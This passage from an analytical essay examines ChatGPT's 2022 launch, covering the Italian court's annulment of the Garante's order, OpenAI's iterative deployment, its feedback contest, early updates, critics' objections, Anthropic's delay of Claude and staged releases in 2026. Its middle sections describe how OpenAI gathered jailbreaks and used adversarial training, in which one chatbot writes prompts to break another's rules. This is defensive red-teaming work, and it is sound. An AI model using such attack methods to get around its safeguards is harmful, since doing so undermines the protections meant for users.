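The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm largely sides with the court. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), its lawyers stress that the date of the final decision is an objective test, while people can argue endlessly over whether a violation is continuing or complete. They also point out that the Irish authority can presumably still take up the case against OpenAI.

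Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country. OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT, so they doubt that the Irish authority has power over violations that were complete before February 2024. If they are right, the judgment took the case away from Italy and left no other authority able to pursue it.

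Christakis and Monga illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no establishment in the EU and that a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open a subsidiary in one member state, have it recognised a month before the first fine, and end all the other cases at once. They think the EU Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

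The court has the better argument on predictability, and the EDPB's opinion does say that any pending proceeding will move. But the judgment also quotes a sentence from the opinion that better supports the Garante, which says violations "must be committed over a certain period of time" for such a change of establishment to occur. The judge read this as describing the most common cases, but it could equally mean that the EDPB was not considering completed violations at all.

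The breach notice shows the difficulty most clearly. OpenAI's deadline for notifying the Garante passed on 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish subsidiary existed. The Irish authority, which did receive a notice in time, has little apparent reason to punish OpenAI for failing to notify the Garante. But Ireland could examine training and accuracy without relying on anything that happened in 2022, because OpenAI has continued to train models and ChatGPT has continued to make mistakes.

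### Appeal and action in Ireland

PPC Land, a trade publication, reported in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the annulment and lists no appeal. The Garante described the removal of decision 755 as temporary, which suggests that it wanted to keep open the possibility of an appeal.

Ireland has not publicly penalized OpenAI for the launch. When the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary appeared in March 2026, no European authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's first four months. The Irish authority's fines for 2025 totaled just over €530.77 million, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. TikTok accounted for €530 million, so OpenAI can't have received a large fine that year.

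Ireland's Data Protection Commission has mostly dealt with OpenAI through supervision, in which its staff question a company and recommend changes without opening a formal inquiry. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September report on five years of this work, covers several issues the Garante had raised, including transparency, legal basis, the right to object and children. On 4 December, the commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced recent discussions with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

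Supervision can't establish whether OpenAI broke the law in 2022, and it sets no precedent for other companies, but it can take place before a release. OpenAI had no DPIA for any authority to review when it launched ChatGPT. In 2025, the Irish authority reviewed the company's DPIA for ChatGPT Agent before that feature launched in the EU, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

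## Learning from use instead of testing longer

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI planned to release ChatGPT, watch how people used it and correct it. It never expected to find all of the chatbot's faults before the launch. In the launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT "the latest step" in that policy and promised regular updates.

### How the correction loop worked

The feedback loop began with users, who could mark bad answers on the chat page and report text that the moderation filter had missed or wrongly flagged. OpenAI hoped these reports would reveal problems it did not yet know about.

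OpenAI also ran a feedback contest from launch day to 31 December. Under the rules in *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), three employees would judge the entries in January and award up to twenty prizes of $500 in OpenAI API credits. They would give equal weight to insight into harm that could arise in ordinary use, novelty, and ideas for collecting feedback from a wider range of people.

The criteria were sensible because they favoured new information over repeats of well-known jailbreaks. But the prizes totalled at most $10,000 in credits, while the bug bounty of April 2023 paid out about $18,000 on its first day. The rules also excluded anyone under 18 and residents of Italy, two groups that the Garante later tried to protect.

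Staff also added jailbreaks they found on Twitter and elsewhere to the training and testing data. Training on a jailbreak should teach a later model to refuse it, and testing on it shows whether the fault has come back. A report of a jailbreak therefore helped later users more than the person who made it. "All of the data that we're seeing feeds into a future model," Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven.

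OpenAI also generated attacks automatically, using a method called adversarial training. One chatbot writes prompts meant to make another break its rules, and developers add the successful attacks to the second chatbot's training data. Jan Leike was "very optimistic" that this would make jailbreaking much harder, though he was not sure the problem would ever go away. The method can produce attacks far faster than staff can collect them from Twitter. It also doesn't require public use, so OpenAI could in principle have done more of it before the launch.

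### The first updates

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the early changes:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | Fewer refusals; conversation history for some users; a trial of a daily message limit |
| 9 January 2023 | Better factuality; a button to stop an answer |
| 30 January 2023 | Better factuality and mathematics |
| 13 February 2023 | Changes to the free version so that it could serve more people; a faster default for subscribers |

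In the first entry, two weeks after the launch, the only change OpenAI named in the model's behaviour was that it had become less likely to refuse, even though jailbreaks were common on Twitter. None of the entries up to mid-February mentions jailbreaks, although OpenAI was working to prevent them.

Fewer refusals may well have been an improvement, because ChatGPT did turn down harmless questions. OpenAI did not say what had prompted the change. But a company that relies on user complaints should expect to hear more about refusals than about convincing falsehoods, because users notice a refusal at once but may never find out that a court case ChatGPT gave them was invented.

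The December update also let some users exceed the daily limit in return for feedback. This would have produced more reports, though people who mainly want more messages may not write careful ones.

OpenAI gave no figures for the improvements in factuality. Steven Schwartz's firm submitted a court filing citing cases invented by ChatGPT on 1 March, after both updates. Updates could also bring new risks. Conversation history, introduced in December, showed users the titles of other users' conversations in March.

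### The case for releasing early

Eight months before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had set out its reasons in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Its authors included Leike, Agarwal, Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, who later led the company's policy research.

Their best evidence came from GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks it had identified in its research, such as misleading political content. It later stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse, many of kinds it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. People used the model to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies.

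OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it studied longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and it came to think that short messages might be the greater danger. More laboratory tests of fake articles would probably not have corrected its assumption that long articles were the main threat.

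In 2023 the people who had built ChatGPT made much the same argument. Leike told Heaven that whenever OpenAI had a better model, it wanted to release it and see how it did. Liam Fedus thought that deploying, getting feedback and refining could produce "the most aligned and capable technology". Leike added that OpenAI should still deal in advance with the problems it could anticipate. That qualification matters because OpenAI had anticipated both jailbreaks and hallucinations. The need to discover unknown faults is a good reason to release a model early, but it doesn't justify exposing millions of people to known ones.

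A second argument, about society as a whole, appears in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If AI advances gradually, a company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and people have time to adjust. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" because people judged it by whether they expected sudden or gradual progress.

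For ChatGPT, the second argument is stronger. Teachers, judges and website moderators first had to deal with a chatbot that was often wrong and gave criminals only modest help. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, these groups would have faced a more capable system without any practice. A small release might not have had the same effect, since GPT-3 had been available to developers for more than two years without prompting much public preparation. But a launch that grew over a few months could have given society nearly as much warning.

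### Objections to experimenting on the public

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, responded to the 2025 statement by calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He said no other industry would be allowed to do this. That is an exaggeration, since software companies routinely release unfinished products. A comparison with medicine supports him better, because the first people to take a new drug have agreed to take part in a trial and doctors monitor them.

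ChatGPT's users had at least seen a warning that it was a research preview, but OpenAI's learning from public use also burdened people who had not agreed to it, whether or not they used the chatbot. ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty of bribery, and volunteers at Stack Overflow had to deal with the problems it caused there.

Brundage's criticism is harder to dismiss, because he had helped write the case for iterative deployment and still supported it. By 2025 he had left OpenAI, and he objected to how its new statement described GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and now attributed that decision to an outdated belief in sudden leaps. Brundage, who had been closely involved, said the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared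 lessons at each one.

He also worried that if OpenAI treated past caution as a mistake, its staff might need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could delay a release. "That is a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems," he wrote. Critics in 2019 thought the fears about GPT-2 were overblown, and they may have been right about the model. But a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger doesn't materialise, and nobody had much experience to judge by at the time.

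Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. ChatGPT's model was a small step from its predecessors, but the launch only partly met this standard because it expanded the audience from developers to anyone with a browser.

### What the loop needed in November 2022

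A company can learn safely from use if the first audience is small, if it can see what users are doing, if it can change or withdraw the product, and if the harm done in the meantime can be put right.

ChatGPT did not start with a small audience, although OpenAI had listed "starting with a small user base" among its strategies in March 2022, citing the private tests of GPT-3 and InstructGPT as examples. The aim was to learn at small scale before launching more widely. OpenAI noted in a footnote that these lessons mainly concerned models offered to developers, though some would probably apply to a company's own products. It therefore broke no firm promise in November. But a public chatbot had no outside developer to add safeguards, so OpenAI had more reason to start small.

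The same post described a similar earlier mistake with GPT-3. OpenAI at first saw the model as an internal research artifact, so it removed less toxic text from the training data than it otherwise might have. When it launched ChatGPT in November, it again let a research label influence how much it prepared.

A large audience does find faults sooner, which might seem to make up for the greater exposure. Suppose a fault occurs in a share $r$ of conversations and people hold $v$ conversations a day. If each failure has a probability $d$ of producing a useful report, and OpenAI needs $F$ days after the first report to fix the fault, the expected number of failures before the fix is:

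$$H = \frac{1}{d} + r\,v\,F$$

The term $1/d$ is the expected number of failures up to the first useful report. It does not depend on the size of the audience, though those failures occur sooner with a bigger audience. The term $rvF$ is the number of failures that occur while staff work on the fix, and it grows with the audience. The table assumes that a fault occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, that 1 failure in 20 leads to a useful report, and that the fix takes 15 days, which is the time between the launch and the first listed update.

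| Conversations a day | Days until the first report | Failures before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 35 |
| 5 million | 0.4 | 770 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an audience can also be too small. With 1,000 conversations a day, a rare fault would take more than five years to appear. The middle row is a good compromise and close to what OpenAI expected, since the highest bet among its staff was 100,000 users. The plan to learn from use suited that expected audience much better than the actual one.

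OpenAI could see only part of what its users were doing, because its monitoring tool kept failing and it had few people to act on reports. In the formula, poor monitoring lowers $d$. If only 1 failure in 200 led to a useful report, staff would learn of a fault after 200 failures on average. Posts on Twitter revealed some of what OpenAI missed, but shocking or funny answers spread more readily there than dull mistakes about tax or medicine.

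OpenAI could change or withdraw ChatGPT because it ran on the company's own servers. An update reached every user, unlike an update to a model that people download. OpenAI took the site offline during the data leak of March 2023. On 3 July it switched off ChatGPT's new web browsing feature, which could reproduce the full text of a page on request, and it began restoring the feature only on 27 September, according to its release notes. Withdrawing the whole chatbot would have been much harder once millions of people used it and some paid for it. It had been easier for Meta to take Galactica down after three days because Galactica had few admirers.

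Most of the harm was limited. Moderators could delete a bad answer, and offensive lyrics did little lasting damage. Some harm was permanent, such as the leak of conversation titles to strangers. But GPT-3.5 was not capable enough to make a catastrophe likely, which is the best defence of OpenAI's decision to learn from public use. That defence does not cover the launch's effect on other companies, which no update to ChatGPT could reverse.

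### *Decoding Intentions* and the race between companies

Helen Toner raised that effect while she was still on OpenAI's board. She co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper is about how governments can tell whether states and companies mean what they say about AI. It focuses on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to keep its word. A company's public commitment to test its models is an example, because breaking it would damage the company's reputation.

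One of the paper's three case studies covers the release of language models. Toner and her co-authors thought that GPT-4's system card had partly failed as a signal of OpenAI's care because ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed their safety and ethics reviews or tried to get around them, and Google had created a "green lane" to approve products faster. This looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. The paper contrasted the launch with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, which showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

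Sam Altman objected to the paper in an email to colleagues that the New York Times saw. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He thought any criticism from a director carried weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of AI developers. The board dismissed Altman the following month.

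The objections in the email concern Toner's position as a director and the timing, not whether she was right about the race. A chief executive can reasonably mind when a director publicly compares his company unfavourably with its main rival. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission, so a race that weakened safety reviews was their concern.

The paper probably gives ChatGPT a little too much responsibility for the AI race. Image generators had already set off a boom, and several companies were developing chatbots, so the launch is better described as speeding up a race that was likely anyway. Even so, that effect weakens the argument that early release gives society time to adapt, because that time shrinks if competitors respond by moving faster.

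### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences". In a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he again spoke of an arms race that might have left too little time to build such systems safely.

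This account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for caution. The basic fact is credible because the company stated it in March 2023, before it was clear how much it had lost by the delay, but its motives are harder to check.

Anthropic's delay did not prevent a race. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei says in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. If Karen Hao's account is right, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, although Anthropic had decided to hold one back.

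Amodei also accepts the main premise of iterative deployment. He told the CFR audience that developers don't truly know what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". The two companies therefore disagreed more about who should release first, and when, than about whether to learn from public use. Anthropic could study months of ChatGPT's failures before releasing Claude, but this advantage depended on another company releasing first.

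### Staged release in 2026

OpenAI still relies on iterative deployment, but it now describes the policy in terms much closer to those of March 2022. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group inside the company used a new model and encountered failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that testing before release must go together with "limited, monitored deployment" and the ability to pause or roll back.

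A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026 in what Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) calls a phased rollout. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the release started with selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers and added new safeguards. Security specialists are a good first audience for a model that might help attackers, but they are less useful for discovering how a lonely teenager might use it. Developers were a similarly poor guide to how the public would use ChatGPT in 2022.

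Other companies have also become more cautious. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) describes how leading developers increasingly restrict access to their most capable models because of risks in cybersecurity and biology.

Some of OpenAI's caution has been involuntary. In June 2026 it initially offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the US government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the Trump administration and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI's 2025 statement had allowed for limiting some models to trusted users, but it presumably meant to choose those users itself.

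OpenAI does not stage every release. On 17 November 2026 it made both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol available to paying users and developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). By Trager's standard this was easier to justify than ChatGPT's launch, because the new models came less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and went to an audience OpenAI already served. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, with a section on how its staff had used the models before the public could.
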